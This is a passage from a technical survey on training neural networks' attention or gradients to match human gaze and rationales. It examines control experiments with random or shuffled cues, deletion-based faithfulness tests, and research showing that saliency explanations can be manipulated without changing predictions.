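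Limiting the length of the vectors leaves a similar gap. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* proposes scaling all value vectors to the same length so that people can interpret attention weights intuitively. Suppose "dull" has the vector (0, 1) and "Spielberg" has (1, 0), and the final layer multiplies the first number by 20 and ignores the second. Both vectors have length 1, but if "Spielberg" has an attention weight of 0.1, the output is 0.1 × 20 = 2 and comes entirely from that word. The limit should therefore apply to each word's effect on the output, which is Whᵢ + b in Tutek and Šnajder's formula.

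### Penalties on gradients

The gradient in the copied-value network would correctly point to "Spielberg", but a penalty on gradients can still fail because a network can have steep slopes that hardly affect its decisions. For example, the function 0.01 × sin(1000x) never exceeds 0.01, but its slope reaches 10. Adding it to a classifier would change the saliency map and leave nearly all predictions unchanged.

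Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, altered BERT in a similar way. They trained a small second network to have large gradients at the first word of the text while giving every label the same probability, then added its output to BERT's. On film-review sentences, the combined network made the same prediction as the original 99 percent of the time, but the first word had the largest gradient in 99.5 percent of sentences, up from 8.3 percent. Results from integrated gradients, a method that sums the gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, changed little because steep rises and falls cancel out along the path. The first word ranked highest in 2.8 percent of sentences, up from 2.2 percent. That figure reached 47.8 percent when Wang and colleagues also trained BERT itself to have small gradients.

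Models can also have different gradients but identical outputs on the data when the data don't cover every possible input. Suppose two pixels, x₁ and x₂, are equal in every image. The functions x₁ + x₂, 2x₁ and 5x₁ − 3x₂ then give identical outputs on all the images, but their gradients are (1, 1), (2, 0) and (5, −3). *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) concludes from a theoretical analysis that a developer can make a model reproduce arbitrary target explanations without changing its class probabilities on any data point. *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie* (2019) found that Grad-CAM maps can change greatly with minimal change in the predictions.

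The closest parallel to gaze supervision is an experiment in *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023), which used an extra loss term to train the input gradients of image classifiers to match a meaningless patch in the top left corner of every picture. The classifiers were as accurate as those trained the ordinary way. If a network can learn to match a meaningless target without losing accuracy, then matching human gaze is weak evidence that it uses what people looked at.

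Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested gradient penalties with a sensible target, using the exact outline of a garment in place of gaze. They put pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a colored square in the corner, a type of background that went with the type of clothing, or a tint over the whole image. One penalty discouraged gradients outside the outline, and another aligned the whole gradient map with it. These penalties raised the share of saliency inside the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average. Accuracy on images where the shortcut no longer predicted the class rose by at most 1.6 points, even though the researchers had chosen each penalty's strength for its accuracy on those images.

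They also made maps by altering the image, for example by covering parts of it, and observing the output. Those maps improved less, and less consistently, than the gradient-based ones. This is what we would expect if the penalties changed the gradients more than they changed what the classifiers relied on.

Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, found a similar gap with brain scans. Their extra loss required only that Grad-CAM maps stay consistent when the scan was flipped or cropped, with no human cue. With this loss, the brightest point of the map fell inside the tumor in 36 percent of scans, up from 27 percent. One deletion-type measure improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. They trained with a single random seed, so the small differences on those measures may be noise.

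### Training on masked inputs

The human cue can also be used to select the network's input. If training includes the word "dull" by itself with a negative label, the encoder has no name to copy and must learn that "dull" is negative. Dembinsky and colleagues tested this approach by including images of only the garment in training, one of several objectives they adopted from Ying and colleagues. This raised accuracy without the shortcut by up to 4.8 points on average, three times the best result of the gradient penalties. The classifiers also did better on the garment alone and relied less on the shortcut alone. The gains were clear for the corner square and for strongly predictive backgrounds, which masking removes, but weaker for the tint, which also covers the garment.

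In principle, a network can treat masked inputs as a separate task. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, deliberately built a system that does this. A detector recognizes whether a text is complete, contains only the highlighted words, or lacks them. The system sends complete texts to an ordinary classifier and gives the other two kinds whatever confidence produces the best score. On film reviews, the comprehensiveness score of attention maps rose from 0.18 to 0.89, although the maps and the predictions on complete reviews stayed the same. The score for randomly chosen highlights also rose, from 0.01 to 0.65. A network trained on masked inputs could likewise learn to use "dull" when it appears alone and "Spielberg" when both words are present.

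Dembinsky and colleagues' classifiers did not behave entirely like that, because their accuracy improved on complete images. Masked training is therefore better supported than either kind of penalty as a way to change what a model relies on, but it does not make the model's maps faithful. When backgrounds matched the clothing 95 percent of the time, masked training improved accuracy and increased reliance on the garment, but all six explanation methods scored lower on a test of whether the highlighted regions affected the output.

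### When a match with gaze would mean the same evidence

Different attention weights can produce the same output. For example, if three words have the values 1, 2 and 3, the weights (0, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) both give 2. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) cites a proof that, under certain assumptions, infinitely many sets of weights give the same prediction. It proposes "efficient attention", which reduces such sets to a single one. Even unique weights would not be enough to show which words the model used, because they apply to vectors that may contain information copied from other words.

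The examples above suggest four conditions that together would be enough for a model to match gaze without using what people looked at. Here uᵢ is the score of word i, which is Whᵢ + b in Tutek and Šnajder's formula.

- Each score depends only on its own word, which rules out copying.
- No score is larger than some limit c, in either direction, which rules out enlarged values.
- The output is the weighted sum of the scores and nothing else, so no information goes around the attention layer.
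- The weights match gaze on the text in question, and the pattern of weights does not itself reveal the label.

Suppose people give a share γ of their gaze to certain words. Under these conditions, all the other words together can contribute at most (1 − γ)c to the output, which is 0.2 when γ = 0.9 and c = 2. If the output is −1, the words in the first group must have supplied at least 0.8 of it. If the output is close to zero, the conditions guarantee nothing. Whatever the output, they don't show which words in that group contributed.

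This guarantee is weak for gaze recorded during reading, because people spread their time over most of a sentence. If the words they favor receive only 0.6 of the gaze, the other words can contribute up to 0.8, so an output of −1 guarantees a contribution of only 0.2 from the favored words. A rationale that puts all its weight on a few words would give a much stronger guarantee.

The fourth condition can fail with real gaze. In the chest X-ray experiment described earlier, radiologists' eye movements alone predicted the diagnosis better than guessing, so attention weights that copied them would carry information about the label. As a partial remedy for codes in the attention weights, Bai and colleagues train the later layers with random attention and freeze them before training the attention layer, so the later layers never learn to use a code.

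Meeting the first condition lowers accuracy on some tasks. Mohankumar and colleagues compared an LSTM with a network that applies attention to words without any context. On film-review sentences, the network without context reached 80.1 percent, close to the LSTM's 81.8. On questions about news articles, it reached 37.4 percent, compared with the LSTM's 63.1. Transformers meet neither the first condition nor the third, because they mix words in every layer and carry information around each attention layer. Researchers can find out whether a transformer's gaze-like attention reflects the evidence only by changing the input or the network and observing the output.

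## Experiments that replace human cues with random or simpler ones

Gaze supervision often makes a model more accurate, but that doesn't necessarily mean the model has begun to use what people looked at, though researchers tend to take it as a sign that it has. An extra loss term can raise accuracy on new data whatever it contains, because it makes quirks of the training data harder to memorize. This effect, called regularization, can come from random numbers as well as from gaze.

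A cue-replacement control can distinguish the two explanations. Researchers repeat the training with the same network, loss and examples, but replace the human cue with something else. Suppose a classifier labels 70 percent of texts correctly when trained without cues, 75 percent with gaze maps, and 74 percent with random numbers instead. Four of the five points of improvement then don't depend on where people looked. The choice of substitute matters because each one preserves different properties of the human cue.

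| Substitute | What it still gives the network |
|---|---|
| Random scores | An extra loss term, with no information about the input |
| Gaze maps shuffled among inputs | The typical shape of a gaze map, such as a bias toward the center of an image |
| Word frequency | One property of words that affects reading times |
| Inverted maps | The human cue with its ranking reversed |

If random scores improve accuracy as much as gaze does, the improvement is not evidence that the model relies on what people looked at. If they help less, the model has learned something from the human cue, but its attention map could still misrepresent how it makes individual predictions.

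### Word frequency in place of gaze

Readers dwell on rare words, so Barrett and colleagues repeated their training with word rarity instead of eye-tracking. They took the logarithm of each word's frequency in the British National Corpus, a large collection of British English, then reversed and rescaled the values to run from 0 to 1, with rare words scoring highest. The network learned to match these scores on the same sentences that had supplied the gaze values. The table gives F1 from 0 to 100, averaged over ten random starting points.

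| Test data | No cue | Word rarity | Gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative text messages | 43.77 | 45.24 | 45.77 |
| Positive text messages | 57.08 | 57.45 | 58.50 |
| Negative tweets | 35.70 | 37.78 | 40.23 |
| Positive tweets | 63.63 | 64.78 | 64.96 |
| Errors in learner essays | 83.84 | 83.89 | 84.28 |
| Abusive tweets, smaller dataset | 68.29 | 68.54 | 69.30 |
| Abusive tweets, larger dataset | 74.16 | 75.48 | 75.61 |
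| Mean | 60.92 | 61.88 | 62.67 |

Gaze raised the mean by 1.75 points and word rarity raised it by 0.96, so a word-frequency list gives 55 percent of the gain without any eye-tracking. That share ranged from 11 percent on the learner essays, where gaze helped little anyway, to 91 percent on the larger set of abusive tweets. Gaze did better than rarity on all seven tests. Barrett and colleagues report that this advantage is statistically significant, but they tested significance on only one of the ten starting points.

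The remaining 0.79 points may not come from readers' sense of what is relevant. Reading times also depend on word length and on how predictable a word is in its sentence, and the experiment controls for neither. It also includes no comparison with random scores, so some of the gain from word rarity may be regularization. The researchers also tuned two settings for each task that the ordinary network lacked, the weight of the extra loss term and the share of training batches drawn from the eye-tracking corpus. This tuning may have produced a small gain by itself.

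Barrett and colleagues describe gaze as a regularizer and suggest that it keeps the network from depending on surface patterns that are missing from new texts. Most of the improvement was in recall, the share of true cases that the network finds, which rose from 57.23 to 59.10 on average. Regularization would explain the better scores, but it doesn't imply that the network bases its decisions on the words readers dwelt on.

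### A gaze predictor with and without gaze

Sood and colleagues' system uses a second network to predict reading times and multiplies the attention scores by them. Their controls change what this second network has learned. They scored shortened sentences with F1 and paraphrases with BLEU-4, which measures how many runs of up to four words the output shares with a reference text.

| Version | Paraphrasing, 50,000 training examples | Paraphrasing, 100,000 examples | Shortening |
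|---|---|---|---|
| No predictor | 24.62 | 27.81 | 83.4 |
| Predictor starting from random values | 25.26 | 27.11 | 83.7 |
| Predictor already adapted to the other task | 23.43 | 27.60 | 83.8 |
| Gaze predictor, frozen | 25.73 | 28.26 | 83.9 |
| Gaze predictor, trained further on the task | 26.24 | 28.82 | 85.0 |

The predictor adds about 10 million parameters to the paraphrasing network and 49 million to the shortening network, and extra parameters can improve a network by themselves. The randomly initialized version has as many parameters, but it improved results only slightly on two of the three tests and worsened them on the third. The full system's larger gain therefore depends on what the predictor learned beforehand.

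The frozen version is the best test of gaze itself, because its output remains a prediction of reading times throughout training. It achieved 1.11 of the full system's 1.62-point gain on the smaller paraphrasing set, 0.45 of 1.01 on the larger one, and 0.5 of 1.6 on shortening. The rest of the gain appeared only when the task error could change the predictor, when nothing kept its output close to human gaze. A predictor adapted to one task also worked poorly on the other, and on paraphrasing, the one adapted to shortening did worse than no predictor.

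Even the frozen predictor's advantage may not come from eye-tracking. The predictor had first learned from simulated reading, and Sood and colleagues' controls did not include a predictor trained only on the simulation or only on word frequency. Barrett's results suggest that a simple frequency score might have achieved much of the same gain.

### Random and inverted maps in visual question answering

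The best-known control experiment that replaces human cues concerns HINT, a gradient penalty that Selvaraju and colleagues trained with mouse-tracked maps. They evaluated it on VQA-CP, a dataset where the most common answers to each type of question differ between training and test. For example, the most common answer to "What sport" questions might be "tennis" in training and "volleyball" in the test, so a network that guesses from the question alone will do badly.

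HINT raised accuracy on this test from 39.49 to 46.73 percent. When Selvaraju and colleagues applied the same ranking loss to the attention weights instead of the gradients, accuracy was 39.37 percent, no better than without cues. To explain the difference, they masked image regions one at a time and recorded the change in the network's score for its answer. The size of the change had a rank correlation of 0.10 with the attention weights and 0.48 with the gradients. They concluded that HINT produces a model that is "right for the right reasons."

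In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) tested that conclusion by replacing the maps. They also tested Self-Critical Reasoning (SCR), a related method by Wu and Mooney. SCR uses people's written explanations of the answers to sort image regions into important and unimportant ones. It penalizes the network if an unimportant region has a larger gradient for the correct answer than an important one.

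The inverted cues replaced each importance score s with 1 − s, so the network learned to give its largest gradients to the regions people had ignored. The random cues either stayed the same throughout training or changed with every pass through the data. The table also shows accuracy on VQAv2, the ordinary version of the dataset, where the usual answers stay the same. All figures are averages of five runs.

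| Training | HINT, VQA-CP | SCR, VQA-CP | HINT, VQAv2 | SCR, VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cues | 48.2 | 49.1 | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| Inverted cues | 48.0 | 49.2 | 60.3 | 59.1 |
| Fixed random cues | 48.1 | 49.1 | 59.5 | 61.4 |
| Changing random cues | 48.1 | 49.2 | 59.4 | 61.5 |

Without either method, the network scored 40.1 percent on VQA-CP and 64.4 percent on the ordinary dataset, VQAv2. Both methods raised accuracy on VQA-CP by 8 or 9 points, whether the cues were human, inverted or random, and lowered it on VQAv2.

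The 8-point gain came mostly from yes-or-no questions. HINT with human maps raised accuracy on these from 41.1 to 65.2 percent, and HINT with random maps raised it to 66.9 percent. Accuracy on counting questions, where one would expect attention to the right objects to help most, rose by less than 2 points in either case, and accuracy on the remaining questions hardly changed. Accuracy on the training data fell from 84.0 to 73.9 percent. In VQA-CP, the answer "no" is more common than "yes" in the training data but less common in the test data. A network that had become less biased toward "no" would therefore show this pattern even if it used the image no better than before.

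To check this, Shrestha and colleagues designed a regularizer that uses no cues. It pushes the score of every answer, including the correct one, toward zero. When they applied it to a fixed 1 percent of the training questions, accuracy on VQA-CP reached 48.9 percent, slightly higher than HINT's.

They suggest that any such disturbance makes the network forget which answers are usual. This remains a hypothesis, because the new loss term shouldn't change the answers of a perfectly trained network. Suppose an answer is correct for a share q of similar questions. The ordinary loss is lowest when the network gives that answer a score of q. With the extra term at equal weight, the total loss is lowest at q/2. Halving every score leaves the highest-scoring answer the same, so the improvement must come from how a limited amount of extra training disturbs an imperfect network. Whatever the mechanism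 is, it doesn't require information about where people look.

Human cues did have some effect. After training on mouse-tracked maps, HINT's gradients had a rank correlation of 0.10 with those maps, compared with 0.05 or 0.06 with random cues and 0.01 without cues. On VQAv2, HINT lost about 3 points with human maps and 5 with random ones. On questions that were neither yes-or-no nor counting, SCR scored 48.0 percent with human cues and 45.1 percent with random ones. The overall score hid this advantage because SCR did worse with human cues on yes-or-no questions.

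Shrestha and colleagues also counted a correct answer as improperly grounded if the region with the largest gradient was not among the three most important regions in the human cue. Even with human cues, 70 percent of HINT's correct answers and 80 percent of SCR's were improperly grounded. The percentages were higher with random and inverted cues. The human cues thus made HINT's saliency maps somewhat more plausible, but they did not cause the rise in accuracy that had seemed to show the network was using the right evidence.

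### Cues that did better than random ones

Ying and colleagues replied with VISFIS, a method that does need correct cues, which are maps of important regions. It trains the network to answer correctly when given only those regions, and to spread its confidence evenly over all answers when given only the others. It also penalizes gradients on unimportant regions and rewards a match between the whole gradient map and the cue.

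They tried it on three datasets with different kinds of cue. CLEVR-XAI contains computer-generated scenes of simple objects, and its cues are exact outlines of the objects a question depends on, made without human judgment. GQA uses photographs, and its cues are boxes around the relevant objects, selected by the program that generated the question. Only VQA-HAT uses mouse-tracked maps, which were collected by Das and colleagues. The table gives accuracy on out-of-distribution questions, where the common answers differ from those in training, as in VQA-CP.

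| Training | CLEVR-XAI (generated outlines) | GQA (object boxes) | VQA-HAT (mouse-tracked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cues | 36.80 | 31.80 | 28.76 |
| New random masks at each step | 39.08 | 31.65 | 29.34 |
| HINT's loss | 37.96 | 31.99 | 27.38 |
| VISFIS | 43.78 | 34.88 | 31.21 |
| VISFIS with random cues | 33.28 | 29.93 | 27.51 |

VISFIS improved accuracy on all three datasets, but with random cues its accuracy was lower than with no cues. The VQA-HAT results exclude yes-or-no and counting questions, so the gain on that dataset can't come from unlearning a bias toward answering "no". HINT's loss function brought no clear gain on any dataset.

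The gain from mouse-tracked maps was 2.45 points, about a third of the gain from generated outlines. The 95 percent margins on these two VQA-HAT scores are a little over 1 point each. Part of the difference may arise because the generated outlines are precise and complete, while people sometimes uncover parts of an image unrelated to the question. Gaze maps would probably be even noisier than mouse-tracked maps.

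The comparison with random cues also makes VISFIS look better than it should. A random cue that stays fixed throughout training harms the network by training it to answer from regions that may not contain the answer. New random masks at each step are a fairer comparison, because they train the network on incomplete images without directing it to the wrong regions. On CLEVR-XAI, such masks brought 2.28 of the 6.98 points that VISFIS gained, and the other 4.70 required correct cues.

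Ying and colleagues randomized the cues for one part of VISFIS at a time and found very unequal effects. On CLEVR-XAI, accuracy fell from 43.78 to 36.70 percent when the cues were random for training on only the important regions, and to 39.58 percent when they were random for gradient matching. Accuracy was 44.20 percent when they were random for the penalty on unimportant regions, so that penalty was not benefiting from the correct cues. The team did not pursue training the attention weights because early experiments suggested that it was ineffective. This agrees with what Selvaraju's team found and is discouraging for gaze supervision, which usually targets those weights.

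The benefit was also much smaller in a stronger network. LXMERT, a transformer pretrained on images and text, scored 73.76 percent on the same CLEVR-XAI test without cues and 74.83 percent with VISFIS.

### Accuracy and plausible maps

Ying and colleagues then tested whether predictions with more plausible maps were more often correct. They collected 4 million predictions on CLEVR-XAI and sorted them by how faithful their explanations were, as measured by sufficiency or comprehensiveness. When explanations were highly faithful, answers were correct about 90 percent of the time for the most plausible maps and about 12.5 percent for the least plausible. Plausibility had essentially no relationship with correctness when explanations were unfaithful.

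This is expected, because unless a map is faithful, the fact that it highlights the right object is not a sign that the network used that object. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern is a correlation, and plausibility here means agreement with generated outlines, not with human gaze.

The results differ when whole networks are compared instead of single predictions. A network's average plausibility had a correlation of only 0.14 (± 0.19) with its accuracy. On CLEVR-XAI, VISFIS produced the most accurate network of this type, but its maps had a plausibility (rank correlation with the outlines, multiplied by 100) of 22.67, below the 28.82 of the network trained without cues. Training only to match the gradients to the outlines raised plausibility to 37.20, but accuracy reached only 41.61 percent, so choosing the network with the more plausible maps would have meant choosing the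 less accurate one.

Nor did the explanations become more faithful overall. The table gives deletion scores on CLEVR-XAI, in percentage points of confidence.

| Training | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No cues | 34.66 | 47.56 |
| New random masks | −5.29 | 22.48 |
| Matching the gradients to the outlines | 26.86 | 35.18 |
| VISFIS | −0.30 | 29.51 |

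VISFIS greatly improved sufficiency but made comprehensiveness worse. Random masks did the same, so most of the change probably comes from training on incomplete images. A network trained with missing regions stays confident when given only a few regions, and it also loses less confidence when the highlighted ones are removed. Ying and colleagues conclude that cues generally did not make the networks easier to explain. The one exception was a network trained to answer from the important regions and to be uncertain without them, with no term for matching the gradients. Its sufficiency of −5.18 and comprehensiveness of 37.15 were the best combination they found.

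### What out-of-distribution accuracy can establish

VISFIS improves accuracy only with correct cues, but this does not show whether the extra correct answers rely on the right part of the image. *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) examined how often networks answer such test questions correctly without relying on the relevant regions. It used the same type of network as the studies above, trained without cues, and took the relevant regions from mouse-tracked maps.

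About 72 percent of the correct answers on VQA-CP were badly grounded, as were 74 percent on a test set drawn from VQA-HAT by the method Ying's team used. Changing which answers are common evidently doesn't remove all the shortcuts. For example, a network can still combine the question's wording with the picture's general setting and answer correctly without using the relevant object. A method could therefore score higher on these tests through better shortcuts.

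Reich and Schultz built a stricter test from GQA. Their networks received a list of the objects in each picture, with names, attributes and positions, instead of the pixels. For a question whose answer was "cat", they changed the relevant entry in the list to "dog" or another animal, changed the expected answer to match, and left the question unchanged. Four ordinary networks answered 40 to 43 percent of the original questions correctly, but only 14 to 21 percent of the altered ones. They gave correct answers with bad grounding to no more than 6 percent of the altered questions. A gain from human cues on a test like this would be much stronger evidence that the network had learned to use the relevant object.

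Ying and colleagues also looked for measurements on ordinary test data that could predict which networks would handle changed answers. For instance, they measured whether a network kept its answer when they altered unimportant regions. Across 100 networks, ordinary accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.86 with out-of-distribution accuracy, and adding these measurements did not improve the prediction. The measurements may still describe how a network uses an image.

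### Shuffled and absent gaze in written reasoning

Newer studies use larger models, and one of them uses real eye-tracking and includes controls that replace the human cues. Sarch and colleagues had a large model write reasoning steps based on people's fixations, then trained a smaller model on those steps. In one control, they gave the large model fixations from a different trial. In another, the large model wrote the steps from the image and question alone. The table shows accuracy averaged over six tests of chart reading, counting and visual search, before any reinforcement learning. It also shows how well the image locations in the smaller model's reasoning predict where people looked. A score of 1 bit means the locations make people's actual fixations twice as likely as a uniform guess would.

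| Training of the smaller model | Accuracy | Match with gaze, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5% | 0.46 |
| A step for every fixation | 55.9% | 1.04 |
| A step for every fixation, shuffled gaze | 55.8% | 0.01 |
| Fixations as an optional guide | 65.3% | 0.84 |
| No gaze | 64.2% | 0.71 |

Shuffling the fixations destroyed the match with human gaze but didn't change accuracy. This looks like Shrestha's result, but here there was no gain to explain, because training with one step per fixation had barely improved on the untrained model. The comparison shows that a model's written steps can match human gaze closely or not at all without affecting how often the model is right.

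Using fixations as an optional guide raised accuracy by 9.8 points, but the version without gaze gained 8.7 points, so most of the improvement came from the large model's written reasoning. The other 1.1 points are uncertain because the margins that Sarch and colleagues report come from evaluating each trained model three times, not from repeating the training. They also trained two other base models on gaze, but didn't run the no-gaze control for them. In a further test with the optional guide, a version labeled "shuffled" scored 63.4 percent, slightly below the version without gaze, but they don't say what they shuffled.

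After reinforcement learning, the models trained with and without gaze both reached 68.8 percent, but the gaze-trained model's locations still matched human fixations better (1.15 bits versus 0.99). Sarch and colleagues also had a language model check one randomly chosen step in each of 1,500 answers. The step made a claim the image supported and pointed to the right place in 74.9 percent of the gaze-trained model's answers and 70.5 percent of the other model's. Two people checked 100 of the answers and agreed with the language model on about 85 percent.

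Gaze therefore made the written reasoning describe the image more accurately, which helps a reader who wants to check a claim about a chart. But a step can describe the image correctly and still play no part in producing the answer. Neither the match with gaze nor the check of the claims tests whether the steps affect the answer. A deletion test could, for example by covering the locations that the steps mention and recording whether the answer changes.

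### Predicted gaze in robot policies

In robot control, the evidence for gaze still comes mainly from comparisons with training that uses no cue. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* trained a policy's attention to match heatmaps from a gaze-prediction network. The average success rate over four sets of simulated tasks rose from 82.0 to 90.8 percent. A policy with a different architecture improved from 68.5 to 74.2 percent, and a real robot's success rate at placing a cube on a plate rose from 32 to 44 percent.

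The predicted heatmaps resemble real gaze fairly well. The researchers tracked the eyes of people watching videos of the simulated tasks, and the 32 image regions people looked at most overlapped with the predictor's 32 highest-ranked regions by 69 percent on average. But the main experiments compare training with the gaze penalty only to training without it, so they can't show whether any effect comes from the content of the heatmaps or from adding any extra penalty on attention.

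The success rate depended heavily on the weight of the gaze penalty. The 90.8 percent came from a weight of 0.001. At 0.01 the rate was 82.2 percent, no better than without gaze, and at 10 it fell to 41.6 percent. The researchers take this as evidence that gaze works best when it is weighted lightly. A regularizer would also be expected to help at small weights and do harm at large ones.

They also tested the policies under altered lighting and with camera noise. On tasks that depend on an object's position, altered lighting lowered the success rate to 89.1 percent with gaze training and 77.2 percent without it, so the advantage of gaze training grew from 9.6 to 11.9 points. These tests changed the camera images but not the gaze heatmaps, so they measure how robust the policies are, not why gaze training helped.

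Training with heatmaps taken from unrelated videos, at the same weight of 0.001, would show how much of the gain is regularization. Another useful substitute would be a plain outline of the object the robot has to grasp. People handling objects look mostly at the one they are about to pick up, so the outline might work as well as predicted gaze.

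## Deletion tests on models whose attention was trained

A deletion test more directly addresses whether a trained attention map highlights the words a network uses, which neither higher accuracy nor a closer match with human cues can establish. Few teams that trained attention have run one, and most of those that did used rationales instead of gaze.

### Searching for the most influential word

Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, trained an LSTM to classify how one party in a sentence feels about another, or affects it. For example, given "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare and is too expensive", the network should classify socialized medicine as bad for Medicare. Annotators had marked the words that express each relation, and an extra loss term trained the network to put more attention on those words.

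The team then measured how long a person would need to find the most influential word using only the attention map. To identify that word, they replaced each word in turn with an "unknown word" token and chose the one whose replacement lowered the network's confidence most. The number of probes needed is that word's position when the words are sorted by attention, highest first. The mass needed is the total attention on the words ranked above it.

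Suppose "hurt" is the most influential word, and the attention weights are 0.5 on "Medicare", 0.2 on "medicine", 0.1 on "hurt" and less on every other word. Probing words in descending order of attention finds "hurt" on the third probe, and the mass needed is 0.7. Searching the nine words in random order would take five probes on average, with an expected mass of about 0.5.

Zhong and colleagues used two sentence datasets. GFBF sentences describe one party helping or harming another, and their rationales average fewer than two words. MPQA covers positive, negative and neutral attitudes in news text, and its rationales average more than four words. The GFBF faithfulness figures below are for sentences the network classified correctly.

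| Measure | GFBF, ordinary | GFBF, trained | MPQA, ordinary | MPQA, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80.4% | 88.7% | 62.4% | 68.7% |
| Plausibility: probes to reach a marked word | 8.00 | 1.55 | – | – |
| Plausibility: judged the better explanation | – | – | 18.0% | 34.7% |
| Faithfulness: probes to reach the most influential word | 8.46 | 2.02 | – | 16.98 |
| Faithfulness: mass needed | 0.78 | 0.10 | – | 0.69 |

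On GFBF, training made the attention map both more plausible and more faithful. Ordinary attention did worse than a random order, and in the Medicare sentence it focused on "Medicare" instead of "hurt". Training on just 100 rationales reduced the search to 2.06 probes. The ordinary network may already have relied on words like "hurt" while its attention was on other words, in which case training partly corrected the map. Training also changed the network itself, since accuracy rose by 8 points.

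For MPQA, crowdworkers compared the two maps on sentences that both networks had classified correctly. They preferred the trained attention almost twice as often as the ordinary attention, though 47.3 percent of about 700 judgments were ties. Yet finding the most influential word with the trained map took longer than searching at random, so people can prefer a map that is a poor guide to the network. The paper gives no matching figure for ordinary attention on MPQA, so we can't tell whether training made the map more or less faithful.

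Zhong and colleagues suspect that the longer rationales are the cause, because they contain words the network doesn't need, such as "over" in "dissatisfaction over". Another possible cause is that a map trained to put its weight on the marked phrase will rank the most influential word low if that word lies outside the phrase.

### Hate speech

In *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected 20,148 social media posts and had three annotators label each one as hateful, offensive or normal. For hateful and offensive posts, the annotators also highlighted the words that justified the label, about 5 of the 23 words in an average post. The researchers trained the attention of a recurrent network and of BERT to match this highlighting. They then ran deletion tests on the same networks, using the five words ranked highest by attention and the five ranked highest by LIME.

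*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025) used the same posts but trained only one of BERT's 144 attention heads. Each table cell gives the score without rationale training, then the score with it. Agreement is an F1 score for picking out the highlighted words.

| Network and map | Accuracy | Agreement with rationales | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
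|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, attention | 62.1% → 62.9% | 0.369 → 0.506 | 0.278 → 0.281 | 0.001 → 0.039 |
| Recurrent network, LIME | 62.1% → 62.9% | 0.386 → 0.407 | 0.308 → 0.343 | −0.075 → −0.075 |
| BERT, attention (Mathew and colleagues) | 69.0% → 69.8% | 0.497 → 0.411 | 0.447 → 0.424 | 0.057 → 0.160 |
| BERT, LIME | 69.0% → 69.8% | 0.468 → 0.452 | 0.436 → 0.500 | 0.008 → 0.004 |
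| BERT, one trained head (Eilertsen and colleagues) | 69.0% → 69.6% | 0.497 → 0.651 | 0.447 → 0.417 | 0.057 → −0.013 |

In the recurrent network, attention became much more plausible, but comprehensiveness hardly changed and sufficiency got slightly worse. BERT's attention got worse on both deletion scores and, surprisingly, matched the rationales it was trained on less closely than before. But the comprehensiveness of BERT's LIME maps improved, so training on rationales may have made BERT depend more on a few words without making its attention better at identifying them. LIME has an advantage on this test, though, because it builds its maps by removing words, as the test does.

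Eilertsen and colleagues describe their explanations as more faithful. Sufficiency improved, but comprehensiveness was slightly lower, and Ying and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained on computer-generated outlines. The Eilertsen row doesn't compare the same attention map before and after training. Its "before" scores come from Mathew and colleagues, who used the last layer's attention in ordinary BERT, whereas the trained head is in layer 8.

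Other results in the study are a stronger reason for doubt. The researchers tried every head in layers 6 to 11, and the choice made little difference to classification or agreement with the rationales. Raising the weight of the attention loss from 0.05 to 100 increased agreement from 0.54 to 0.68, while the classification score stayed between 0.67 and 0.69. If almost any head can learn to reproduce the rationales with little effect on classification, that head's attention may have little to do with how the network classifies.

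One post used a racial slur in a friendly way. The trained head put 99 percent of its attention on the slur, yet the network correctly classified the post as normal. The attention loss applied only to offensive and hateful posts, so the head had probably learned to find words that annotators tend to highlight, regardless of the label the network predicted.

### Studies that measured only plausibility

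In *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021) trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They supervised its attention with highlighted words and words from people's written explanations. Supervising three heads in the last layer worked better than supervising all twelve.

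Accuracy rose from 89.77 to 90.17 percent, averaged over 25 runs. With shuffled cues it fell to 89.50 percent, so the gain was not just regularization. On harder sentence pairs, which a classifier that saw only the second sentence had misclassified, accuracy rose from 79.36 to 80.15 percent. The attention also became much more plausible. Its F1 score for finding highlighted words rose from 49.8 to 69.1 in the second sentence and from almost zero to 56.9 in the first.

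Stacey and colleagues call the trained attention more interpretable, but they ran no deletion test. Their evidence that the network itself changed is indirect. In the layer below the trained heads, the share of attention on the first sentence rose from 31 to 55 percent. Together with the gain on the harder pairs, this suggests that BERT began to use the first sentence more. Deleting that sentence and measuring the change in BERT's confidence would test this directly.

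In *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of making an LSTM's attention more plausible. The first penalized attention that was spread over many words. The second pulled attention toward nouns, verbs and adjectives, weighted by simple rules. The third pulled it toward rationales. They tested all three on hate speech, restaurant reviews and inference between sentences.

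Rationales made attention more plausible on all three tasks but lowered performance on inference. The simple rules had little effect on hate speech, but on restaurant reviews they sometimes outperformed the rationales. A moderate penalty on spread-out attention helped, but a strong one lowered F1 on the inference task from 0.815 to about 0.793. For one pair of sentences, the strong penalty left the network attending only to "with" in the first and "rug" in the second.

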